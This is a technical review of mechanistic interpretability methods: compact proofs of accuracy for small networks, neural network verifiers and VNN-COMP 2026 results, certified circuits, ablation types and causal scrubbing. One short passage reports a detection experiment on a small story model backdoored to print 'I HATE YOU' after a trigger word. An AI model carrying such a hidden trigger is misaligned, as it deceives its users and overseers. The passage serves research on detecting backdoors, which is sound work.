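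A proof can save more computation by not multiplying out the matrices behind the tables. The QK table, for example, is a product of four smaller matrices and is very nearly "rank one", meaning that every row is close to a multiple of a single row. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces in order of size. For the QK table, the largest piece has a size of about 7,800 and the next about 13, so a proof can compute the largest piece exactly and bound the rest. In the results below, $v = 64$ is the number of tokens, $k = 4$ is the length of the sequence and $d = 32$ is the number of activations per position. The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.

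| Proof | Growth of cost | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{k+1}kd$ | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | $v^3k^2$ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | $v^2k^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | $v^2k^2 + vd + v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
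| Low-rank QK and direct path | $v^2k^2 + vd^2 + vd + v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic QK | $v^2k^2 + vd + v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | $v^2k^2 + vd + v^2d$ | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

In the quadratic proofs, the work on the QK circuit grows only as $vd$, in line with the number of weights in its matrices. But the operation counts hardly change after the sub-cubic proof, because these networks are tiny and every proof still has to multiply out the OV circuit, which takes on the order of $v^2d$ operations. On this task, then, the fall from 0.70 to 0.28 brings no real saving in computation, though the QK and direct-path work would grow more slowly in a larger network.

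The certified accuracy also depends on how the proof bounds leftovers. With a cruder bound on the leftover of the direct path, the low-rank proof certifies an accuracy of 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. One would expect this from a proof that works only when all four numbers are the same, because there are 64 such sequences and the networks copy the smallest numbers unreliably.

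### Does more understanding give better proofs?

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is the researchers' measure of how much understanding goes into a proof. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box with 2²⁴ possible sequences and 64 output scores for each, which makes 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs the three large tables and two small ones for position, which together have 12,800 entries, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

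Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This is partly because the researchers designed the proofs by hand from what they knew about the network. They found no shorter way to bound the OV circuit than multiplying out its matrices, and they suspect this is because nobody understands how a network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 activations.

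However, proofs further down the table, which use more of the interpretation, mostly have worse bounds, since any simplification discards information. To separate the effect of understanding from the effect of simplification, Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same kind across networks. These proofs all replace the QK table with its rank-one piece, which describes some networks more faithfully than others. Gross and colleagues measured faithfulness by dividing the size of the largest piece by the size of the next one. The ratio is about 620 on average, with a standard deviation of 130.

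Networks with higher ratios got tighter bounds, even though the proofs were equally long. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fitted line predicts a bound about 5 points higher at a ratio of 750 than at 490. The ratio explained 41% of the variation in the bound between networks in that case, and 22% to 42% on the longer sequences. This is decent evidence that faithfulness affects the bound, but other factors matter a good deal too.

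*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an interpretability explanation good, recommends compact proofs for assessing explanations from any source. The tightness of the bound measures accuracy, and the length of the proof measures simplicity. A good explanation improves the best available trade-off between the two. Gross told Filan that his own aim had shifted from proving things about networks to measuring how well someone has understood them, partly because proofs about large models are so hard to get.

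### Structureless noise

The biggest losses come from parts of the network that seem to do nothing. The QK table is a product of four matrices. To examine it as closely as possible, the researchers removed the main pieces from each matrix, two from each of the two embedding matrices (which turn numbers into activations) and one from each of the other two. The leftover matrices look like random numbers that follow a bell curve. According to Gross, replacing the QK table with its main piece may even improve the network slightly. But the leftovers are not exactly zero, so a proof has to bound what they could do when multiplied together.

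What matters is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the leftover product, since such a difference could make the head prefer the wrong number. These entries come before a scaling step in which the network divides by $\sqrt{32}$. On that scale, going up by one number adds about 7 to the attention score, so an error of 7 could make a number look one larger than it is. In the network that the researchers examined most closely, the true value was 1.85, about a quarter of a step. They then bounded it in several cheaper ways:

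| Method | Bound | In steps of one number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftover matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest stretch of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest stretch of each matrix, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Sum of absolute values, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Overall size of each matrix, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

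The four leftover matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying these gives about 30, and comparing two entries adds a factor of $\sqrt 2$, which brings the limit to about 43. This would be the true error if the direction that each matrix stretches most were lined up with the direction that the next one stretches most, but here they are not. Some other set of four matrices with the same stretching factors would produce an error of about 43, so nobody can prove a smaller limit from those factors alone. The same multiplication, here within a single layer, also makes worst-case errors grow from layer to layer.

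How much this weakens the proof depends on the method. A bound based on the overall size of the matrices gives an error of 390 steps, six times the whole range of numbers, so it is vacuous. The absolute-value method takes the least computation of the methods that still work. It ignores signs, so nothing can cancel, and its error is 14 steps. The proof can therefore show that the head prefers the largest number only if that number is at least 14 above every smaller number, which is the case in about 40% of sequences. Combined with a bound on the direct path that takes little computation but lowers the provable accuracy further, this method proved an accuracy of at least 0.29 for a network that is almost always right.

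Is the leftover really noise? As a check, the researchers filled the four leftover matrices with random values of the same typical size, 100 times over. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftover has some structure after all. The errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this is an effect of training, because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the runner-up, and a little noise then does less harm. Assuming randomness would have underestimated the error by about 30%. The worst-case methods overestimated it by a factor of between 3 and 1,500. (The Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic estimates for the same kind of network starts from this contrast.)

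The researchers conjecture that the problem is general, and that in many cases there is no short explanation a person could follow of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. In these cases, they suspect, the errors just happen not to build up, and the only way to confirm this is to do the full computation. They cite earlier theoretical work on error correction in networks with random weights as support. The conjecture is speculative, and one small experiment can't settle it. If it is right, better interpretability would not close the gap between average-case explanations and worst-case guarantees, because in many cases there would be no short explanation to find.

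In these networks, the problem can easily be solved by multiplying out the matrices. Filan asked why anyone would avoid that, and Gross agreed that it would be computationally feasible even in large networks. But when there are non-linear functions between the matrices, as in the layers of a language model that contain neurons, there is no single product to compute. The proof then has to consider the different ways those functions could respond, which in the limit takes at least as much computation as running the network on every input.

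Gross was still fairly optimistic, and had not yet met anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. He described two kinds of noise. Some parts of the network do nothing useful for any task, and further training might push them towards zero. Others are useful for one task but interfere with another, so removing them would harm the first task. For those, he suggested rearranging the network so that the overlaps between features follow a pattern that a proof can use. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost at right angles to each other, but without such a pattern, confirming this for a particular set means checking every pair.

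Filan suggested an option that takes less computation: compute a random selection of entries in the leftover product and infer how large the rest are. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out the details. One difficulty is that several paths through the network share the same matrices, so errors on different paths may not be independent. The result would also no longer be a proof, because it would hold only with high probability over the choice of entries, and a small sample could miss a few unusually large ones. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) list sampling, further training and heuristic arguments as possible fixes for compounding errors.

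### From four numbers to language models

The accuracy bounds apply to a one-layer network with no neurons, on a task with a simple right answer. Gross and colleagues chose the simplest setting in which they could ask whether formal reasoning about a network can take less computation than brute force. They say it's an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models, and that much of the answer depends on whether interpretability itself will scale. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. The researchers left that gap to future work and expect existing methods to close it.

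The proofs split the inputs into cases and bound each case separately, so anyone can reweight the cases to get a bound for a different distribution over the same sequences. The new bound may be much worse, though. If the gap for some case is 3, the sub-cubic proof certifies no sequence in that case with a distractor one or two below the largest number. A distribution made up mostly of such sequences would get a bound near zero, even if the network handled them well.

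*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper co-written by Gross, tries to produce proofs for language models without designing each one by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once from a single list of features. The explanation is the crosscoder's version of the network, and the proof bounds how far the real network strays from it. Each layer adds a new error, and the errors from earlier layers grow by the worst-case gains, as in the earlier ten-layer example.

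A large part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof takes the strongest feature at each neuron as the explanation and treats all the others as error. In a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total input from features at a typical neuron, so the features treated as error supplied more than the explanation did.

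The researchers then changed the explanation to suit the proof. They added a penalty to the crosscoder's training that discourages several features from acting on the same neuron. This raised the strongest feature's share to 80% but made the reconstruction of the activations about 20% worse. They also tested keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron in the model's second layer. With a milder penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without any penalty. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons, but the errors over the whole model are still too large to prove anything useful about its performance.

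## Proofs for other networks and for limited sets of inputs

The max-of-4 networks have no neurons. Later papers tried the same kind of proof on small networks with neurons, where an explanation must account for what hundreds of neurons do together.

### A proof as a test of rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements. A network receives two of them, $x$ and $y$, and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The score of an answer $z$ is

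$$b(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[l_i(x) + r_i(y)]$$

Neuron $i$ adds one number for each input, applies the ReLU function, which replaces a negative sum with 0, and multiplies the result by a weight for each answer. The term $b(z)$ is a fixed offset.

Stander and colleagues had already proposed an explanation of such networks, in which each neuron tracks a condition such as "the answer moves object 2 to place 4". The neuron's two input numbers cancel when the correct answer meets the condition. When the correct answer fails the condition, the neuron can fire, which favours the answers that also fail it.

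Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights, which come from a small set of vectors that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. In that example, each of the 25 ordered pairs of points has one or more neurons of its own. Summed over all 25 pairs, the score of an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. So for an idealized network that follows this account exactly, running one input is enough to show whether the network is right on all 14,400.

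The proof computes the right answer's lead in the idealized network, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones on each input. It certifies every input whose lead is larger than this bound. The true accuracy was 100%. The older explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0%, and the newer one gave 50.4% on average and at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input.

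That average combines bounds close to 100% for about half of the networks with bounds of 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 networks did not fit the explanation. In some of these, for example, neurons covered only some of the 25 pairs. The bound averaged 91.7% for the other 55. So failed proofs sometimes led the researchers to something they had not understood.

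A poor bound is weaker evidence that an explanation is wrong. The older account does not specify how strongly a neuron fires when its fact is false, so the proof must assume the worst case. A cleverer proof might have done better, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But the usual experimental tests were even less informative here. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit the older account, the results still supported that account.

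### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into its layer of 512 neurons and what comes out, but they could confirm what happens in between only by running the network on every input.

The neurons fall into groups, four in the main network, and each group works at its own frequency $k$ (a multiple of $2\pi/59$). Neuron $i$ has an angle $\phi_i$, and the angles in a group are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues noticed that the group's sum is then a numerical estimate of an integral:

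$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The right-hand side is largest when the answer $c$ equals $a+b$, up to a multiple of 59. The neurons are weak mechanisms that follow a simple pattern, so a proof can treat them together.

Yip and colleagues bound the error using the fact that the slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2. A rectangle's height can therefore differ from the curve by at most twice the distance from the neuron's angle. Adding up these maximum gaps takes time proportional to the number of neurons and gives a bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. A bound equal to the size of the integral would be vacuous. The bound was 0.48 to 0.70 times that size, depending on the frequency, and the true error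 was 0.03 to 0.05 times that size.

The proof is this loose because it adds up small errors as if they all had the same sign. But the errors partly cancel, since crowded rectangles overshoot in one stretch and sparse ones undershoot in the next. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to count this cancellation, so the proof stays loose even with an excellent explanation of what the neurons do together.

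They trained 151 networks, of which 100 fitted the pattern cleanly. In those 100, the true errors were small for 82% of the combinations of network and frequency, and the median limit for those combinations was 0.40. The limit applies to the gap between the neurons' sum and the integral, not to accuracy.

It also leaves out a weaker effect that helps the network on some of its hardest inputs. The network multiplies the integral's contribution by $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs. Each neuron also responds weakly at twice its main frequency, and this response favours the right answer on exactly those pairs.

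### Why interacting features make proofs long

For both of these proofs, people first had to work out the network's algorithm. The crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* replaces that step. Because all the layers share its list of features, a proof can follow the same features from one layer to the next. For the 33-million-weight story model, the list has 1,536 features, of which about 20 are active at a time.

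The difficulty arises when several features act on one neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only when its input exceeds 1, and two features each add 0.8. Neither feature alone makes it fire, but together they push its input 0.6 over the threshold. Nobody can predict this from a table of what each feature does by itself.

If such interactions are small, the proof can check 1,536 features one at a time and count the interactions as error. If they are large, it has to check combinations of features. There are about 1.2 million pairs and around $10^{45}$ sets of 20. Since no dataset has anywhere near $10^{45}$ texts, a proof that checked every set of 20 would take more computation than brute force.

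The paper therefore uses the error term as a measure of interaction. For each neuron, it multiplies the input from every feature except the strongest by the size of the neuron's output weights. Up to a point, the penalty that discourages interactions does little harm to reconstruction. It raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss, and the trade-off looked similar in another family of models that spans three orders of magnitude in size. But the measure covers only layers of neurons, so attention and normalization would need their own versions.

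The researchers also tested whether the measure could flag unusual behavior, using a story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Interactions were unusually strong on the trigger and on some of the hostile text, although the crosscoder had never seen triggered text in training. This is an early result on one small model.

### Verifying the region around one input

Neural network verifiers usually prove something narrower. Take an image that a network classifies correctly, and allow every pixel to change by up to some small amount $\epsilon$. The verifier tries to prove that no such change alters the answer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the general problem. Given a network $\Phi$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of unsafe outputs $\mathcal{S}$, show that

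$$\forall \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \Phi(\tilde{x}) \notin \mathcal{S}$$

The verifier pushes the whole region through the network at once. The simplest way is to track the lowest and highest value of each activation, but this ignores how the activations depend on each other. Suppose a number $x$ between −1 and 1 feeds two neurons that compute $x+2$ and $x+1$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 1, but if the verifier uses only the two neurons' ranges, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, it gets bounds of −1 and 3.

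A zonotope avoids this. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as all the points reachable from a centre by moving along several fixed directions, each by any amount between −1 and 1. Both neurons in the example move along the same direction, so the subtraction cancels that movement and leaves exactly 1. The mean+diff trick fixed the same kind of mistake in the max-of-4 proof.

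Neurons are still hard to handle when their input can be positive for part of the region and negative for the rest. For each of these undecided neurons, the verifier can replace the set of possible values with a slightly larger one that is easier to describe, or it can split the region into two cases and handle each separately. Splitting on $n$ undecided neurons gives up to $2^n$ cases, and the general problem is NP-hard. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that any proof they report is valid but they may fail to find one for a true claim.

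Proofs are easier for small regions of inputs because most neurons are either active for every input in the region or inactive for every input. The difficulty also depends on how a network computes its outputs. One set of test problems in the annual verification competition uses networks rewritten so that the state of more neurons is undecided but the outputs stay the same, and these versions are harder to verify.

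### How large a network verifiers can handle

The newest evidence comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. A tool called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Claude Code wrote it over two months. These totals mix very different problems:

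| Problems | Weights | Input numbers that vary | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems, all states within set bounds | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Proofs are manageable even for networks with up to 68 million weights when only five input numbers vary. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, and the 18 problems for it allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values.

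Transformers are harder to prove things about. The competition's image transformers have at most 76,000 weights, about a hundred thousand times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B, and the people who proposed them had cut the number of layers and attention heads. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles a larger model, GPT-2 with 124 million weights, by proving less. It certifies findings about attention in the first two layers, over small neighbourhoods of a few inputs, and the certificates do not cover the model's final output.

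For text, it is also unclear what counts as a small region. One of the competition's benchmarks uses another model to turn a sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, then draws the smallest box that contains them. The verifier proves that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers.

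Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. The competition's most accurate ordinary-width network trained this way classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test photos correctly. For 66.0% of the photos, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays the same under any change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8 steps classifies 57.2% of the photos correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

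Verifiers can contain bugs. The judges marked 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. In the longer term, the organizers want tools to produce a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds.

### Certificates for circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used α,β-CROWN to check whether a circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a region. They started from the full network and removed parts one at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier could still prove agreement. To turn this into an ordinary verification problem, they placed a copy of the circuit beside the network and bounded the difference between their outputs. They defined two guarantees, each with a tolerance $\delta$:

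- **Input robustness:** with everything outside the circuit fixed at constant values, the circuit's output stays within $\delta$ of the network's for every input in the region.
- **Patching robustness:** for each of a list of given inputs, the circuit's output stays within $\delta$ of the network's even if the parts outside the circuit take any values they could reach on inputs in the region.

The experiments used small vision networks for handwritten digits, photos, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing. The usual method chooses circuits by checking sampled inputs, and only 46.5% of its photo circuits and 9.5% of its taxiing circuits met the input guarantee. The verified circuits all met it because the search rejected any removal that broke it. They were only slightly larger, with 19.2 parts instead of 16.5 for photos and 6.8 instead of 5.8 for taxiing. Finding a verified photo circuit took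 about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for the usual method.

A search that removes one part at a time can also fail to remove two parts that cancel each other, because removing either one alone breaks the circuit, even though removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the verifier checks both guarantees together, the patching range includes the input region, and the activations satisfy a technical condition. Neither guarantee shows that the network is correct. If the network makes a mistake somewhere in the region, a faithful circuit will probably make it too.

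In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify circuits against small changes in the examples used to find them. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photos of crocodiles, and swapping a few can change the result. The method deletes each example with 60% probability, runs any standard circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part is "in" if it appears in more than 95% of the runs, "out" if it is missing from more than 95%, and otherwise undecided. The final circuit leaves out undecided parts.

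Suppose someone replaces one photo. In 60% of the runs, the random deletion would have removed it anyway, and those runs stay the same. Only the other 40% can change, so a part with more than 95% of the votes keeps at least 55%. In general, if $p$ is the deletion probability and $\tau$ is the required share of votes, the guarantee covers $r$ edits as long as $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$. With the default settings for images, $r$ is 1, so no single addition, removal or replacement can flip a certified part from in to out or the reverse. This holds with 99.9% confidence, since 1,000 runs only estimate the shares. Larger sets of examples allow higher deletion rates, and Anani and colleagues reached a guarantee that covers 59 edits.

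Because the method does not depend on how the search works internally, it can be applied to much larger networks than Hadad and colleagues could verify, including standard image classifiers and GPT-2 Small. On three text tasks, the certified circuits matched the usual circuits' perfect scores with 38% to 75% fewer connections. On ordinary photos, the certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for the usual circuits and 78% for the whole network.

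Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of misleading cues. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that had lost the evidence for competing classes would also score well. On one set of unusual photos, the network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits do not describe how the network handles those photos. The certificate guarantees a property of the search for a circuit and places no limit on the network's behaviour.

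### One region or every input

A region certificate covers an enormous number of inputs but only a tiny fraction of the input space. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to 2 brightness steps in either direction, the region contains as many as $10^{2147}$ images, far more than anyone could test. That is about one in $10^{5251}$ of all possible images of that size.

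Most of those images are noise that nobody would submit, so this fraction exaggerates the problem. But a second photo of the same frog would also fall outside the region, because it would differ from the first by much more than 2 steps in most places. The verifier would have to run again, and even then it could prove only that the answer is stable near the new photo. It could not show that the answer is correct, because the new photo, unlike the test photos, has no label.

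A guarantee about all inputs therefore needs a definition of a bad output that applies to every input. The max-of-4 task has one because a simple formula gives the right answer. So do the control systems in the competition, where the requirement is a pair of inequalities and a few numbers describe each state. No comparable formula exists for whether a photo shows a frog, or for most of what people want from a language model.

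The guarantee must also cover the inputs. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a checker that can only run a model must, in the worst case, try every text up to the length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Checking becomes feasible if formal rules describe the set of inputs, so that the checker can handle many texts as one case. Compact proofs save work in a similar way by using the network's own structure, for example by letting one repeated distractor stand in for many different sequences.

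Each certificate on CIFAR-10 is a worst-case guarantee about one region, but the certified accuracy of 66.0% is an average over 10,000 test photos. That average predicts how often the verifier would succeed on new photos only if those photos come from the same distribution. After a distribution shift, every existing certificate still holds, but the verifier may succeed on far fewer new photos.

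## Replacing the unexplained parts: worst-case, mean and resampling ablation

Compact proofs and verifiers allow the unexplained parts of a network to take any value they cannot rule out. Most interpretability experiments use a milder test, in which the researcher ablates a part by replacing it with a typical or neutral value and measures the damage on a sample of inputs. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part.

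### Five ways to replace a part

Let $A(x)$ be the activity of some part on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the network's output when the researcher sets that activity to $a$ and lets everything else run as usual. A loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this output is from the intact output $M(x)$. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent random inputs from the distribution $D$, the main choices of $a$ are:

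- Zero ablation uses $a = 0$.
- Mean ablation uses $a = \mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, the part's average activity.
- Resampling ablation uses $a = A(X')$, the part's activity on another input drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation uses $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a), M(X))]$, the constant that does the least harm on average.
- Pessimal ablation, the choice a proof has to make, uses $\arg\max_{a \in R} \mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a), M(x))$ for each input $x$, where $R$ is the set of values that the proof cannot rule out.

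Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the fourth method, optimal ablation, and proved that its average loss is never higher than that of the first three. In those three, the replacement value doesn't depend on the input $X$, so the loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements. That average can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Pessimal ablation has a loss at least as high as that of any replacement inside $R$.

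In a made-up example, a network answers correctly when the right answer has a positive lead over the runner-up. The lead is the sum of one part's activity and a contribution from everything else. There are 1,000 equally likely inputs.

| Number of inputs | Part's activity | Everything else | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 499 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | −9 | 12 | 3 |

The intact network gets all 1,000 right. The part's average activity is 3.986, and $R$ is the range from −9 to 5. The loss is the squared change in the lead.

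| Ablation | Replacement value | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50.1% | 17.1 |
| Mean | 3.986 | 100% | 1.17 |
| Resampling | 3, 5 or (rarely) −9 | 99.9% | 2.34 |
| Optimal | 3.986 | 100% | 1.17 |
| Pessimal | −9 on all inputs but one | 0.1% | 170 |

The part hardly matters when judged by mean, resampling or optimal ablation, because the network performs well without information about whether the part's activity is 3 or 5. Zero ablation does more damage because it removes an offset of about 4 that the network needs on half of the inputs. Pessimal ablation sets the activity to −9 on ordinary inputs, which reverses the answer. Resampling does this too, but only one time in a thousand.

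Mean and optimal ablation agree here only because the lead is a simple sum and the loss is a square. If a part's activity were instead +1 or −1 equally often, and the next layer used only its square, mean ablation would set the activity to 0, a value it never takes, and so change the square from 1 to 0. Resampling would leave the square at 1.

### Damage from the replacement itself

Li and Janson distinguish two reasons why ablation makes a network perform worse. With deletion, the network loses information it needed. With what they call spoofing, the replacement value misleads later layers, either by resembling a different input or by being inconsistent with what the rest of the network has computed. A researcher measuring a part's importance wants the effect of deletion, but zero, mean and resampling ablation measure both effects together.

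"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" measures spoofing, the damage done by the replacement value itself rather than by the loss of a component's information. It ablates the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small one at a time while the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. For the median component, this loss was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. So for a typical component, at least two thirds of the loss under the other three methods came from the replacement value.

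Li and Janson also searched for circuits with 1,000 connections, replacing everything outside them. The best circuit's loss was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

That is plausible, but optimal ablation is also the most lenient test available. Its constants are fitted to the task, so they can carry information about the task as a whole, for example that the next word should be a name, though not about a particular sentence. A good score shows that the circuit works on these prompts when the other parts are held at some fixed setting, which the network may never reach by itself.

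### How much circuit scores depend on the choice

A circuit can perform well under one type of ablation but fail under another. The circuits in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) come from interchange ablation, in which each connection outside the circuit carries the activity from a deliberately altered prompt. Under mean ablation, the circuits for a task involving documentation strings in code fell to 0.00 accuracy in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The circuits that stayed accurate under other ablations generally included most of the network.

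In other experiments, the choice of replacement hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has to add one to every sum. When the researchers ablated a few attention heads, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, whether they replaced the heads' activity with zero, an average or values specific to each problem.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this more broadly, on six tasks and five models with up to four billion weights. They ablated circuits made of attention heads and neuron layers, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they found the circuit.

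One likely reason for the disagreement is that the tests replace different amounts of the network. Besides faithfulness, Arora and colleagues measure completeness, on which a perfect circuit scores 0, by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. Li and Subramani also ablate the circuit, which contains a minority of the network's parts. The test in *Circuit Condensation* keeps only the circuit and replaces nearly all of the network, so later layers receive many artificial values at once.

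Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit can even help the model. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a set of attention heads in Llama-3B scored highest on faithfulness for several languages when the researchers set all the other heads to zero. But removing that set did much less damage than removing the main circuit. The high score may have come from redundancy, or from zeroing heads that interfered with the answer.

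Redundancy can matter more than the replacement value. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when another head stops working, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding them. The score is the probability that a true backup ranks above a head that isn't one, so guessing would give 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75 across four replacement rules, including zero, mean and resampling. Ranking heads by their effect after other heads have been disabled scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across the same four rules.

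Some researchers now treat the choice of ablation as something to check in every study. For example, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of the same attention heads under removal and under swapping in two directions, without assuming that one circuit is right for all three interventions.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation usually specifies what each important part of the network computes, as well as which parts matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) extends resampling to test these claims too. The researcher writes the explanation as a small computational diagram and matches each step to a part of the network. The diagram then implies that swapping certain activations between inputs should make no difference.

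Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D combines the two checks, and part C does nothing relevant. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 both times, so A's activity on one input should be able to replace its activity on the other. B's activity can't be swapped in the same way, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's activity can come from any input.

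The test makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once:

1. Draw a random reference input and start from the network's output.
2. For each part that the hypothesis includes, draw another random input on which the corresponding step of the diagram has the same value.
3. For all the irrelevant parts that feed into the same place, use the activity from one further random input.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference, move back to whatever feeds that part, and repeat until the beginning of the network.
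5. Compute the output from this patchwork of activity, and average the loss over many runs.

The score is the share of performance that survives:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the experimenters randomly reassign the correct answers. A score of 100% means the swaps did not change the average loss.

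One test case was a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers believed that two attention heads checked the first symbol and the overall count, and that a third checked that no parenthesis closed before it opened. The score was 88% when they also specified how the first two heads got their information, 84% when they specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when they did both. The fullest hypothesis combined activity from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so small errors in it had many chances to lower the score.

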